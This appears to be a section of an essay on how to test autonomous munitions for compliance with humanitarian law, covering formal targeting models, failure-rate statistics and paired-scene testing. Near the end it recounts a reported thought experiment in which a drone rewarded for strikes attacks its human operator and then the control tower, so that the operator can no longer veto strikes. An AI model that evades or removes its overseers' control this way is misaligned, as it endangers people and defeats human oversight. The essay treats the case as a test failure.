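Galliott and Scholz are less sure about tampering that people can't see. The stop-sign trick that Danks describes fooled an image classifier every time when researchers made the marks look like ordinary wear. A second team tried the same signs on a detector, which has to find the sign in a scene as well as name it, and it recognised them all. Galliott and Scholz blame the first result on the method, because the researchers had cropped the pictures perfectly by hand before giving them to the classifier, but they still call for more research. Emblem tests could mislead in the same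 way, because a munition that recognises a red cross in neatly cropped photographs may miss it from a moving aircraft, or the reverse.

### A formal model of the targeting process

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, go further than either design and write the legal tests as formulas. They start from the steps that NATO commanders follow when they choose targets. Their imagined device lists its possible strikes, predicts the results of each, and gives every result a number for military advantage and another for the welfare of civilians. It weights these numbers by how likely each result is. For a strike *d*, this gives

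M(d) = expected military advantage

C(d) = expected civilian welfare, which goes down as expected harm goes up

Suppose a strike has a 90 percent chance of scoring 10 for civilian welfare and a 10 percent chance of scoring 2. Then C = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2.

The device puts each strike through five legal tests. It discards strikes aimed at unlawful targets and strikes that use weapons a treaty forbids in the circumstances. If two strikes offer equal advantage, it discards the one that is worse for civilians, as Article 57(3) requires. It applies a proportionality test and looks for the strike with the highest M × C, which gives the most advantage for the least harm. Any strike that passes must also meet the commander's minimum goals.

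As printed, the proportionality formula passes a strike if M(d) ≤ p × C(d), where *p* is a fixed coefficient. This seems to be a mistake. If *p* is 1 and C is 5, a strike with a military advantage (M) of 4 passes, but one with an advantage of 8 and the same harm to civilians fails, although the law would favour the second. Requiring M × C to reach some minimum would fit the rest of the model. The slip matters little in a theoretical paper, but it shows why testers need validation as well as verification. A tester who only checked that software complied with this formula would miss the error, but one who also ran two simple cases through it and asked a lawyer about the results would find it in minutes.

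The formulas are also looser than the treaty in one place. Article 57(3) applies to targets that offer a "similar" advantage, but the model compares strikes only if their advantage scores are equal, so it would not compare strikes that score 7.0 and 7.1. Someone has to decide how close two scores must be to count as similar.

*Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) presents an experimental verification of an earlier version. Zurek and colleagues think the logic is easier than giving the device its numbers for advantage and harm, which they call the key technical and moral challenge. Those numbers have to come either from formulas that experts write or from a program trained on examples that people have scored. They treat distinction in even less detail, assuming a function that removes unlawful targets and noting that building one would take sophisticated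 recognition software. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers describe the same division between learned components for perceiving the world and explicit rules for the law.

This division lets testers check the rules by reasoning and the perception by experiment. For the ambulance, though, nearly all the risk is in the perception, whose accuracy is an assumption of the model.

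### Judgements that do not translate

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) reports a common objection to autonomous weapons, that they can't recognise the subtle cues that separate civilians from combatants, or active combatants from people who are surrendering or out of the fight. Better cameras would answer part of this objection, but even a perfect camera would not be enough, because whether a person may lawfully be attacked depends on facts that an image doesn't show.

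Whether a civilian is directly participating in hostilities can depend on facts that an image doesn't show. A man carrying a crate to a parked armoured vehicle may have temporarily lost his protection if the crate holds ammunition for a nearby fight, but he almost certainly hasn't if it holds bread. Testers can write both scenarios and assign each a different correct answer, but a munition that receives only the image, which is the same in both, can't get both right except by luck. A fair test would require it to abstain. Zurek and colleagues expect machines to tell military from civilian aircraft fairly soon, but they say a function for recognising direct participation may remain difficult to build.

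Objects with both civilian and military uses raise a similar problem. The munition may recognise a mobile phone mast every time, but that doesn't show whether the enemy is using it this week. A test has to supply information about current use separately, as a commander's intelligence staff would, and then measure whether the munition acts on it and stops acting on it once it is out of date.

Surrender is harder still, because part of the evidence is visible but its meaning isn't fixed. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) grants for the sake of argument that a weapon can recognise enemy soldiers, for example by looking for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. To recognise surrender, it must also detect whether the soldiers have dropped their weapons, left cover and put their hands up. Since people signal surrender differently in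 different circumstances, it may also have to work out what they intend.

Sparrow expected these difficulties to last perhaps several decades. Machine vision has improved a great deal since 2015, which weakens his point about perception more than his point about intentions. Testers could now stage the standard signals, such as raised hands or a white cloth hung from a hatch, and measure how often the munition holds fire. They would have to use the munition's real sensors, because a white cloth may barely show on a thermal camera. They could not stage every way frightened people might signal surrender, and Article 41 protects anyone who does so clearly, whether or not testers tried that signal.

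Radio beacons that announce a surrender would reduce the problem to detecting a signal. Sparrow considers them among several solutions and doubts that any would entirely succeed. Soldiers without a beacon would be no safer than before. He is less worried about weapons that strike soon after launch, because there is little time for anyone to surrender, but the munition over the road may circle for hours.

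Proportionality is hard to translate into a test for a different reason. Zurek and colleagues write that all commanders would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but not on how to compare a museum full of art with a hotel full of guests. If the enemy's high command met in either building, equally reasonable commanders might differ about whether to attack. The law allows for this by requiring only that a reasonable attacker could have made the same judgement. The value of killing the enemy's generals also depends on the commander's plans for the next day, which no sensor on the munition can detect. To use either Arkin's table or the coefficient *p*, someone must supply that judgement in advance as a number.

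### Confining the weapon to easy targets

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that nobody has to solve these problems if the weapons are used only against targets that don't require hard judgements. Sparrow himself lists submarines, warships, fighter aircraft and radar installations as comparatively easy to recognise, and in submarine warfare there may be nothing civilian nearby to mistake for the target. Conroy argues that a weapon can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviours, citing a ship's close-in gun as an example.

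To test distinction in a gun that defends against missiles, testers only need to measure whether it can tell an incoming missile from an airliner or a friendly helicopter.

Because the munition over the road attacks only armoured vehicles, it never has to determine whether a man on foot is taking part in the fighting or whether a phone mast serves the enemy. Armoured ambulances remain a problem, but the commander could narrow the target type again, to tanks with a gun turret, since an ambulance doesn't need a tank's main gun. The munition would then only have to distinguish a turret from a flat roof, which is easier to do and test than recognising a painted emblem.

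Even with this narrow target, a tank crew can surrender, and a tank can stop beside a bus queue. No choice of target type removes either possibility, so the commander has to deal with the risk to bystanders in advance, and must either handle surrender some other way or leave it unaddressed. Confinement also depends on claims about both the weapon and the place. Intelligence officers can check before launch that there are no civilian submarines in an area, and this will probably still be true the next day, but a claim that there are no civilians near tanks on a road may be false within the hour.

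So the reply works best where the target type itself excludes anything protected. A requirement that relies on confinement should state that claim in writing and say who will check it and when, because a test of the munition can't confirm the claim.

### Who sets the correct answer?

Every measure so far has compared the munition's decision with a correct one. Nobody will dispute the correct decision for the parked tank on an empty range. In harder scenes the testers have to ask lawyers, who may disagree with one another.

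Suppose three military lawyers each mark the same 100 scenes "lawful to attack" or "hold fire". They agree on 79 and split two to one on the other 21, with each lawyer in the minority seven times. If the testers treat the majority's answer as correct, every lawyer scores 93 percent on a test whose answers she helped to set. A munition that scores 95 percent may only agree with the majority more often than each lawyer does, so its score does not show that it applies the law better.

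A score of 93 percent is also ambiguous. A munition might get it by differing from the majority in seven scenes over which competent lawyers also differed, or by striking seven ambulances that all three lawyers would have spared. Testers can avoid the confusion by reporting the agreed and disputed scenes separately. They could also drop the disputed scenes, but then the score would cover only the easy part of the law, and anyone who saw it without that explanation would overrate the weapon.

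It helps to find out why the lawyers disagree. One may have seen ammunition in a crate where another saw food, and a clearer image or more intelligence might settle that. Or they may interpret the law differently, for example on whether driving an ammunition lorry counts as direct participation in hostilities. A state can settle this for its own forces by telling its lawyers which interpretation to use, though an ally's lawyers might still mark the same scene the other way. If they weigh military advantage and civilian harm differently, there may be no single correct answer. For those scenes it makes more sense to test whether the weapon's decision falls outside the range that reasonable commanders would accept.

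Testers might decide that in every disputed scene the munition should hold fire or hand the decision to a person. This caution is often good, but it is a policy choice. The law does not forbid an attack just because one lawyer out of three would have advised against it, and a commander may lose lawful targets under such a policy. The same problem arises in training. In the model of Zurek and colleagues, the people who score the examples decide what the device will treat as excessive harm. If they, or people who were taught the same way, also write the test answers, the device may score well because it has copied their view of the law, including any mistakes. It would be better to have a second panel, which has not seen the training examples, write the answers before the munition flies.

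## How many tests would show that a weapon rarely attacks the wrong target?

Once testers have settled the correct answer for each scene, they can count the munition's mistakes. Suppose they repeatedly drive armoured ambulances beneath it, and it never attacks one. That record supports a claim about the next ambulance only if the tests resemble real use, with the same sensors and similar weather, roads and vehicles. Unfamiliar terrain or a deceptive enemy can make real use differ from the tests. Even when the two are similar, it takes many tests to show that mistakes are rare.

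### What a clean record supports

Let p be the failure rate, meaning the chance that the munition attacks any given ambulance. If the trials are independent, the chance that it spares all of n ambulances is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Testers usually look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

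If a weapon completes n trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate with 95 percent confidence is close to 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Testers need 299 trials without a failure to bring the bound below 1 percent.

"95 percent confidence" here means that a munition with a failure rate of 1 percent or more would have less than a one in twenty chance of getting through 299 trials without a mistake. The phrase is easy to misread as a 95 percent chance that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

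If the munition attacks one ambulance during the test, testers have to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

A single failure raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials. With one failure in 299 trials, the bound is 1.6 percent, and the munition would need 174 more trials without a failure to bring it back to 1 percent.

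| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

The true error rate could therefore be much higher than the rate measured in a small test. In the invented test of 1,000 vehicles, the munition with the stricter threshold attacked 1 of 50 ambulances, or 2 percent, but its true rate could be as high as 9 percent.

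Officials have to set the length of the test and the number of failures they will allow before it starts. If they plan 299 trials with no failures allowed, see one failure and then extend the test to 473 trials, a munition with a true failure rate of 1 percent passes 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5. The 299-trial test can also be unfair to the manufacturer, because a munition ten times better than the requirement still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once. A longer test that allows one or two failures would reject fewer good weapons, but the extra flights cost money.

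### What counts as a trial

A flight counts towards the bound for ambulances only if the munition meets an ambulance.

Independent trials are harder to arrange. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) studied software whose failure can kill people, such as aircraft controls. They point out that software doesn't wear out as hardware does. For a given input and internal state, a program is either right or wrong, and its failures look random only because its inputs vary. Flying over the same ambulance at noon 300 times may therefore be little better than flying over it once. If testers fly over ten ambulances 30 times each, and the munition's errors depend entirely on the vehicle, the 300 flights amount to ten independent trials, and the bound is 26 percent.

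The U.S. Department of Defense warns testers that repeating identical conditions reveals some of a system's variability but not how it performs under other conditions. Weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy action can combine in billions or trillions of ways. Testers don't have to try every combination, just as a pollster doesn't have to interview every voter. If a weapon attacks no wrong targets in 299 trials, the result supports an upper bound of 1 percent on its rate of such attacks, however many combinations there are, provided that testers draw the conditions at random and in the proportions in which they occur in use. But testers can't draw a random sample from a war that hasn't started, so they have to guess the proportions. If they guess wrong, the bound may not hold.

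An average can also hide a cluster of failures. A munition that attacks 1 percent of all ambulances may attack every ambulance from one region where the emblem is smaller. To rule this out, testers need a separate bound on the failure rate for each condition that might matter. Testing the four combinations of day or night and dry or wet weather would take 4 × 299 = 1,196 trials without a failure.

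### Few targets among many objects

Even a well-supported failure rate can mislead a commander who doesn't know what share of the objects a weapon encounters are lawful targets. Suppose 1,000 objects pass beneath a series of munitions and only 5 are lawful targets. The munitions detect 95 percent of the lawful targets and mistake 1 percent of the other objects for targets. They would attack about 5 lawful targets (0.95 × 5) and about 10 other objects (0.01 × 995), so only about a third of the strikes would hit a lawful target.

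Yet the munitions' overall accuracy is 99 percent, because they handle 985 of the 995 other objects correctly, and those objects make up nearly all of the total. A munition that never attacked anything would be 99.5 percent accurate.

The share of strikes that hit a lawful target is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the proportion of objects that are lawful targets, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With d and f as above, the share depends entirely on π:

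| Lawful targets per 1,000 objects | Right strikes | Wrong strikes | Share of strikes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 9.99 | 9% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 9.95 | 32% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 99% |

The munition is the same in every row. A manufacturer who tested it on equal numbers of tanks and lorries could honestly report that 99 percent of its strikes were right, but if a commander sent it over a busy road with five tanks, most of its strikes would be wrong. For 95 percent of strikes on that road to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 4,000. Testers would need nearly 12,000 trials without a false alarm to support a rate that low.

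A commander should ask for the detection rate and for a separate false-alarm rate for each kind of protected object she expects to find, including both the observed rate and its upper bound. She also needs to know how many of each will be there, which testing can't show. That estimate has to come from her intelligence staff, and an error in it matters as much as an error in the test. She also has to consider the risk over the whole mission. If the munition attacks 1 percent of ambulances and 24 drive beneath it, the chance that it attacks one of them is about one in five, unless it strikes something else first.

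### Failure rates too low to test

Some engineers have argued that testing can't demonstrate the failure rates that matter most. Butler and Finelli argued this about software that must fail no more than about once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such software would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

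Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. They extended the trend and calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. The later faults cause failures so rarely that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

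If a weapon uses two programs that check each other, testers still have to test them as a pair, because both may make the same mistakes. If each of two target recognisers mistakes 1 ambulance in 100 for a target, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 1 in 10,000. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately produced versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Two recognisers that learned from similar photographs may well both fail to recognise muddy emblems.

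*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. If each mile counts as a trial, then by the formula for clean trials, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Driverless cars will have some fatal crashes, however, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring their death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

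These figures are sometimes a poor guide to weapons. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, so even a tiny death rate per mile means many deaths. A munition meets far fewer ambulances. If an army launched 1,000 munitions and each met 24 ambulances, there would be 24,000 encounters. A failure rate of 1 percent would mean about 240 attacks on ambulances, and a rate of 0.01 percent would mean about two. Supporting the lower rate takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would be very expensive with real aircraft and vehicles but wouldn't take impossibly long. Kalra and Paddock's results are also more manageable for more frequent failures. For example, 1.6 million miles would be enough to bound the rate of reported crashes.

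Butler and Finelli also allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs 1.1 million years of testing to reach their target, but one that handles a single input a day needs 1.3 years. A target recogniser may partly qualify if testers treat each vehicle as one input, because a computer can replay recorded encounters with known vehicles much faster than traffic passes. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case.

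### Adding simulated trials

Testers can get more trials by simulating them. The U.S. Department of Defense expects simulations that run faster than real time to examine trillions of scenarios, but warns that a method can cover so many only by making simplifying assumptions, which reduce accuracy. In its guidebook, the department tells testers to begin with large batches of simulated trials, use them to find where performance starts to break down, and then conduct the expensive live flights under those conditions. If the live results differ from the simulation, testers should correct the model and run the batch again.

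Developers of driverless cars already rely heavily on simulation. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion.

Suppose the munition attacks none of 30,000 simulated ambulances, and testers then restage 299 of those scenes, chosen at random, with real vehicles and get the same result every time. The failure rate in the simulation is below 0.01 percent, but the live flights show only that simulation and reality disagree in fewer than 1 percent of scenes. The munition might attack the ambulance in all of those, so strictly the bound on its real failure rate is still about 1 percent, which the live flights would have given without any simulation.

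Engineers may have good reasons to trust a simulation beyond the scenes they have checked. For example, they may understand very well how a thermal camera responds to wet steel. But the lower bound then rests on that understanding, and they should say so instead of adding 30,000 simulated runs to the number of trials.

### Starting from prior knowledge

Bayesian statistics takes into account what engineers knew before the test, which the formula for clean trials leaves out. An assessor starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate and updates it as results come in. But she may start with more confidence than she can justify, and when there are few failures or none, her starting belief can dominate the answer.

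Zhao and colleagues try to prevent this by having the assessor state only how confident she is that the system meets an engineering goal. They then assume the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that confidence. If she is 90 percent confident that a driverless car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, the car needs 69 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as a human driver, instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If she is only 10 percent confident, it needs 476 million. For the munition, with a goal of a 0.01 percent error rate and a required bound of 1 percent, the same calculation gives 76 error-free trials at 90 percent confidence and 517 at 10 percent.

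The 90 percent starting belief therefore needs justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety system that doesn't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods, together with the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. On the munition, such a system could stop an attack outside the permitted area, and engineers could have high confidence in it, but it couldn't recognise a red cross. The commander most needs prior knowledge about the ambulance, and there the starting belief would have to rest on the learned recogniser, which engineers know much less about.

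A failure also means much more testing for an assessor who started out confident. After one death, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 3.9 billion miles to support a bound of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than three times as many as a common Bayesian method that treats every failure rate as equally likely at the start. However long the test lasts, their method never supports a rate lower than the engineering goal, because the assessor claimed to know nothing about lower rates.

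A software update can also require more testing than the original version did. Suppose a car has already driven the 69 million clean miles and its maker installs an update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no more miles. If she is 99 percent sure, it needs about 19 million. If she is 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million. The number is so high because the old miles can't rule out the possibility that the old version was excellent and the new one isn't, and the method assigns the entire remaining 20 percent to that possibility.

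### Looking for failures on purpose

Most scenes in random trials are easy, so testers can search for hard ones instead. In one version of this approach, which the U.S. Department of Defense calls adversarial testing, testers repeatedly probe for weaknesses and use each result to choose where to look next. The department advises them to avoid scenes where they already know that the software will fail or easily succeed, since they would learn little from the result.

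Fifty trials in deliberately difficult conditions may reveal more faults than 5,000 random ones, but they don't measure the overall failure rate. If the munition attacks 40 of 50 ambulances with mud on the emblem and a low sun behind them, the 80 percent failure rate applies only to those conditions. To calculate how much the fault adds to the overall rate, testers need to know how often the conditions occur. If they apply to one ambulance in 200, the fault adds 0.8 × 0.005, or 0.4 percentage points. An enemy who learned of the fault could make those conditions far more common.

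A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. No formula can convert it into a bound, because the result depends on how skilled the searchers were and whether they looked in the right places. A team that thinks of mud and low sun may not think of a fire engine parked beside the ambulance. Often the most useful result of a search is a repair or a new restriction, such as an order not to fly within an hour of sunset. After a repair, testers need new random trials of the munition before they can state a new rate.

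### Can a soldier's error rate be the standard?

Supporters of autonomous weapons may object that this requirement is too strict, since soldiers also attack the wrong vehicle, and propose that a weapon should only have to do as well as a soldier. The U.S. Department of Defense recommends human performance as a baseline for autonomous systems, but notes that this assumes a human standard exists and is appropriate for the system.

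Combat records are a doubtful source for such a baseline, because the crew that fired may never learn what it hit. Kalra and Paddock found the figure uncertain even for human drivers, though police and insurers have reasons to keep count. They cite an estimate that 25 percent of injuries and 60 percent of crashes go unreported. The death rate also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicles, so a car that matched drivers in one year might not match them later. A rate from a military exercise would be easier to check, but soldiers may shoot sooner because they know nobody will die, or more carefully because an instructor is watching.

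A fairer comparison would give trained soldiers the munition's own sensor images and ask them to decide on the same scenes. Suppose they would attack 2 percent of the ambulances. Testers could show that the munition does no worse by running 149 trials in which it attacks no ambulance. If its true rate were 1.6 percent, though, it would very likely attack at least one. By Kalra and Paddock's method, testers would then need about 6,200 trials for an 80 percent chance of showing that it was better than the soldiers. They would need even more because the soldiers' rate is also an estimate.

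Testers could set a lower standard by using a test of "non-inferiority", which Kalra and Paddock mention. It checks only that the machine is no worse than the human by more than a stated margin. If officials would accept an error rate of up to 3 percent, the same munition would need roughly 500 encounters, but someone would have to justify the additional attacks on ambulances that the margin allows.

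The law requires reasonable, good-faith judgements, as Trumbull writes for the Lieber Institute, so the average soldier isn't a legal standard either. An average includes reckless soldiers as well as careful but unlucky ones, so a weapon that matched it might be matching the results of recklessness. A comparison based on still images would also leave out that a soldier who can't see clearly can often wait, move closer or ask someone on the radio.

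Soldiers and autonomous munitions can also have the same error rate but make errors in different patterns. Munitions with the same software will probably all make the same mistake, while soldiers tend to make different ones. If 100 soldiers each misjudge one ambulance in 50, the errors will probably be scattered. If 100 munitions share a fault in recognising a particular emblem, they may destroy every ambulance of one relief organisation in a night.

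Testers can still use "no worse than a soldier" as a minimum standard if they apply it separately to each kind of protected object and give the weapon and the soldiers the same evidence and the same chance to hold fire. A weapon that attacks more ambulances than soldiers do under those conditions has a serious defect. If it attacks fewer, it has passed a useful test, but its commander must still take any feasible precaution that would reduce the number further.

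## What evidence shows why a weapon holds fire, and not only how often?

A munition's error rate measures how often it attacked ambulances in tests, but not why it held fire the rest of the time. If every ambulance in the tests was white and drove along a paved road, a munition that responds to the red cross, one that responds to white paint and one that responds to paved roads would all get perfect scores. After 299 trials without an error, all three would have the same upper bound on their failure rate. To know whether that bound also holds for green ambulances in fields, testers need to know what the munition responds to.

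### High scores for the wrong reason

Researchers have known about this fault in radar target recognition for about twenty years. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a neural network on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. The network identified the vehicle correctly 99.1 percent of the time. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and trained the network again. It was still correct 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

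This shows that a network could identify the vehicle from the ground alone, not that the original network relied on the ground. A network given only the vehicle scored 98.5 percent, nearly as well as the original. Shaya's results on a newer set of images, covering 40 civilian vehicles in five kinds of scene, are more informative. A network trained on images from two plain scenes scored 96.8 percent on new images from those scenes but only 22.8 percent in three cluttered ones. When Shaya blanked out the background in both training and testing, the score in the cluttered scenes rose to 30.8 percent. The background had evidently caused some of the errors, but most of the drop remained without it, so there was another cause as well.

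### Pairs of scenes that differ in one fact

Testers can tell the three munitions apart by driving the same green armoured vehicle along the same paved road twice, once as an ambulance with red crosses on it and once as an unmarked troop carrier. The munition whose cue for holding fire is the red cross attacks only the troop carrier. The one whose cue is white paint attacks both times, and the one whose cue is a paved road holds fire both times.

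Testers also need pairs of scenes that differ only in a legally irrelevant fact, such as the ambulance's colour, to check that the weapon responds the same way to both. A munition that responds to the red cross only on white vehicles would pass every emblem test that used white vehicles. To catch combinations like this, testers can run all eight versions of the scene: with and without the emblem, white and green, on the road and off it. Each further fact doubles the number, so ten facts would produce 1,024 versions, and testers would have to choose which to run.

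Editing images is cheaper than repainting vehicles, but it can leave traces. A pasted emblem may have sharper edges than a painted one, and the munition may respond to those edges. Shaya checked for a similar problem by training a network on only the position of the blanked-out square. It scored 5.2 percent, against 2.5 percent for guessing, so the network could learn very little from the square's position. Testers could likewise paste a plain patch onto the vehicle in the image and check that the munition still attacks.

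The scenes also have to reach the software through the weapon's own sensors. If a painted cross doesn't show on the munition's thermal camera, the software receives the same image for both scenes in a pair, and training can't teach it to tell them apart. Hinck proposes emblems that work at several frequencies, including some that send out a signal, in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023).

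### Two weapons with the same score

Suppose testers build 200 pairs of scenes, 20 for each of ten kinds of legally relevant fact, such as a protective emblem, a surrender or a crew too badly wounded to fight. In each pair, the weapon may lawfully attack in one scene and must hold fire in the other.

Two weapons each get 380 of 400 scenes right, or 95 percent. Weapon A wrongly attacks in two scenes for each kind of fact. Weapon B attacks in all 20 scenes in which the crew is surrendering, and makes no other mistakes.

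| Measure | Weapon A | Weapon B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 380 of 400 | 380 of 400 |
| Attacks when it should hold fire | 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Lawful targets missed | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Pairs with both decisions correct | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Surrender pairs with both correct | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pairs with both correct, for each other kind of fact | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

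The weapons have the same accuracy, make the same type of error and get the same total number of pairs right. Testers can tell them apart only by counting the correct pairs separately for each kind of fact.

Weapon B fires in both scenes of all 20 surrender pairs, so a surrender makes no difference to what it does. Its decisions are right in one scene of each pair, or 20 of the 40 scenes. A weapon that chose at random would also be right in about 20 scenes, but it would get both decisions right in about five pairs and both wrong in about five others.

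Because Weapon B fires on everyone who surrenders, a commander can restrict it to uncrewed targets. Weapon A's errors don't suggest any such restriction, and its two wrong attacks in only 20 surrender scenes are consistent with a true error rate as high as 28 percent. In this respect, Weapon B is easier to use lawfully.

The pairs wouldn't reveal a problem with an eleventh kind of fact that the testers left out. They also don't show why Weapon B ignores surrender. The cause could be a fault in its camera or its software.

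### When restraint has a price

In these scenes, holding fire does not hinder the weapon's mission. This leaves a gap in the evidence about software that pursues a mission, particularly if engineers trained it by rewarding successful strikes. Software that gives weight to sparing ambulances and software that merely has no reason to hit them may behave identically until sparing an ambulance would hinder the mission.

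Testers can create that conflict deliberately. They might park an ambulance so close to an enemy tank that any strike would destroy both, under orders that forbid such a strike. They then change only how long the munition has left to search. If it holds fire in 98 percent of scenes with an hour left but in only 70 percent with a minute left, its restraint depends on how likely it is to get another chance to strike. A simple recogniser with a fixed threshold should show no change, because it doesn't take the remaining time into account.

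Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a more extreme conflict in what he later said was a thought experiment. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) recounts the scenario. A drone got points for destroying air defences, but a human operator could forbid a strike, and the drone attacked the operator. When instructed not to do that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to control it. In June 2023, the Guardian reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in an Air Force simulation, but the Air Force said it had run no such simulation. Hamilton considered the outcome plausible, but his account is not evidence of how any real drone behaves.

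If testers saw this in a simulation, they couldn't determine the cause from one run, since the drone might have mistaken the operator for an enemy radar. They could run the scene again with an operator who watches but can't forbid anything. If the drone attacked only operators who could stop it, that would be strong evidence that its software treated the operator's veto as an obstacle to scoring points.

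The attack on the tower shows that the new instruction changed what the drone attacked, but the drone was still disposed to remove whatever kept it from earning points. After a repair like this, testers should repeat the scene that failed and also look for other ways the drone could get around the veto, such as flying out of radio range.

Wood argues that tests exist to find such behaviour, and that a drone that showed it would fail the U.S. Department of Defense's review. Developers should then remove the fault or, if they can't, decide whether they can reduce the risk enough or should scrap the project. He also warns that a public outcry over every failed test would encourage developers to hide failures. This seems right. He is less convincing when he says that the imagined drone, though clearly a failure, showed the beginnings of an ability developers want, that of finding new ways to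 complete a mission. A commander can use that ability only if the drone stays within her orders, which the imagined drone did not do.

### New situations and doubtful ones

A disposition should carry over to situations the weapon hasn't met, so testers can keep some kinds of scene secret from the engineers until training is over. Suppose a munition has been trained on red crosses on lorries and armoured vehicles, and the testers then show it a red cross on a farm trailer. If it holds fire, they have better evidence that it responds to the emblem than if it had spared another hundred familiar ambulances. If it fires and the engineers repair it, the testers can't use that kind of scene as a surprise again, because the engineers now know about it.

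A network can become less accurate the more a situation differs from its training. Shaya trained networks on radar images taken from some angles above the horizon and tested them at others. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Success in a slightly unfamiliar scene is therefore weak evidence of success in a very unfamiliar one. A situation can also be new in a way that nobody considered. Wood describes six F-22 fighters that lost navigation, fuel systems and part of their communications in 2007 as they crossed the International Date Line.

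To see how the munition behaves under doubt, testers can cover more and more of the emblem with mud and record when it starts to abstain. As a control, they should put the same amount of mud on a part of the vehicle that doesn't affect its legal status. If the munition abstains just as often, it is probably responding to the mud rather than to doubt about the target.

In another experiment, Shaya trained networks on images of 40 types of vehicle from one angle, and of only 30 of those types from a second angle, 45 degrees away. From the second angle, the networks recognised the other ten types just 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent for networks trained without any images from that angle. The first networks mistook the ten types for one of the other 30 in 89.5 percent of images, apparently because they had learned that anything seen from the second angle must be one of those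 30. Yet they recognised the 30 types 68.6 percent of the time, so a tester who used only those types would have thought the networks fairly competent.

The networks had to name one of the 40 types, so the experiment doesn't show whether a threshold on their scores would have caught these mistakes. Shaya suggests a safeguard that doesn't depend on the scores. The radar's angle to the ground is known, so the system can compare it with the closest angle among the reference images of each vehicle type and pass the case to an analyst when the gap is large.

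### Records from inside the weapon

In the Increment interview, Danks says that explanation and transparency are valuable because they give people the information they need to trust a system in a surprising situation. The U.S. Department of Defense guidebook recommends obtaining this information through cognitive instrumentation. Engineers build tools into the weapon that record its sensor readings, its internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. Testers then change the scene and watch how these records change.

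Such a log could show why Weapon B attacks people who surrender. If the raised white cloth doesn't appear in the sensor image, the camera is at fault. If the cloth is in the image but the software doesn't label it as a surrender, the training data may have had too few examples. If the label is there and the weapon fires anyway, the error is in the decision rules. Each of these faults would produce the same 20 attacks but need a different repair.

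The log is just as useful when the weapon behaves correctly. The guidebook also recommends runtime assurance, in which a simple, predictable program watches the autonomous software and can override it. Suppose the munition spares 50 ambulances, but the log shows that in 30 cases the simple program stopped the attack because the ambulance was too near the edge of the permitted area. Only the other 20 cases are evidence about how the munition responds to ambulances.

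A log entry such as "emblem detected" doesn't prove that the emblem caused the weapon to hold fire. The entry may have had no effect on the decision, like the ethics module that never affects whether a munition fires. Testers can check by changing the entry while leaving the image alone. If the munition then attacks, the entry affected the decision. The guidebook describes test interfaces that make this possible by letting testers adjust a system's inputs and internal state.

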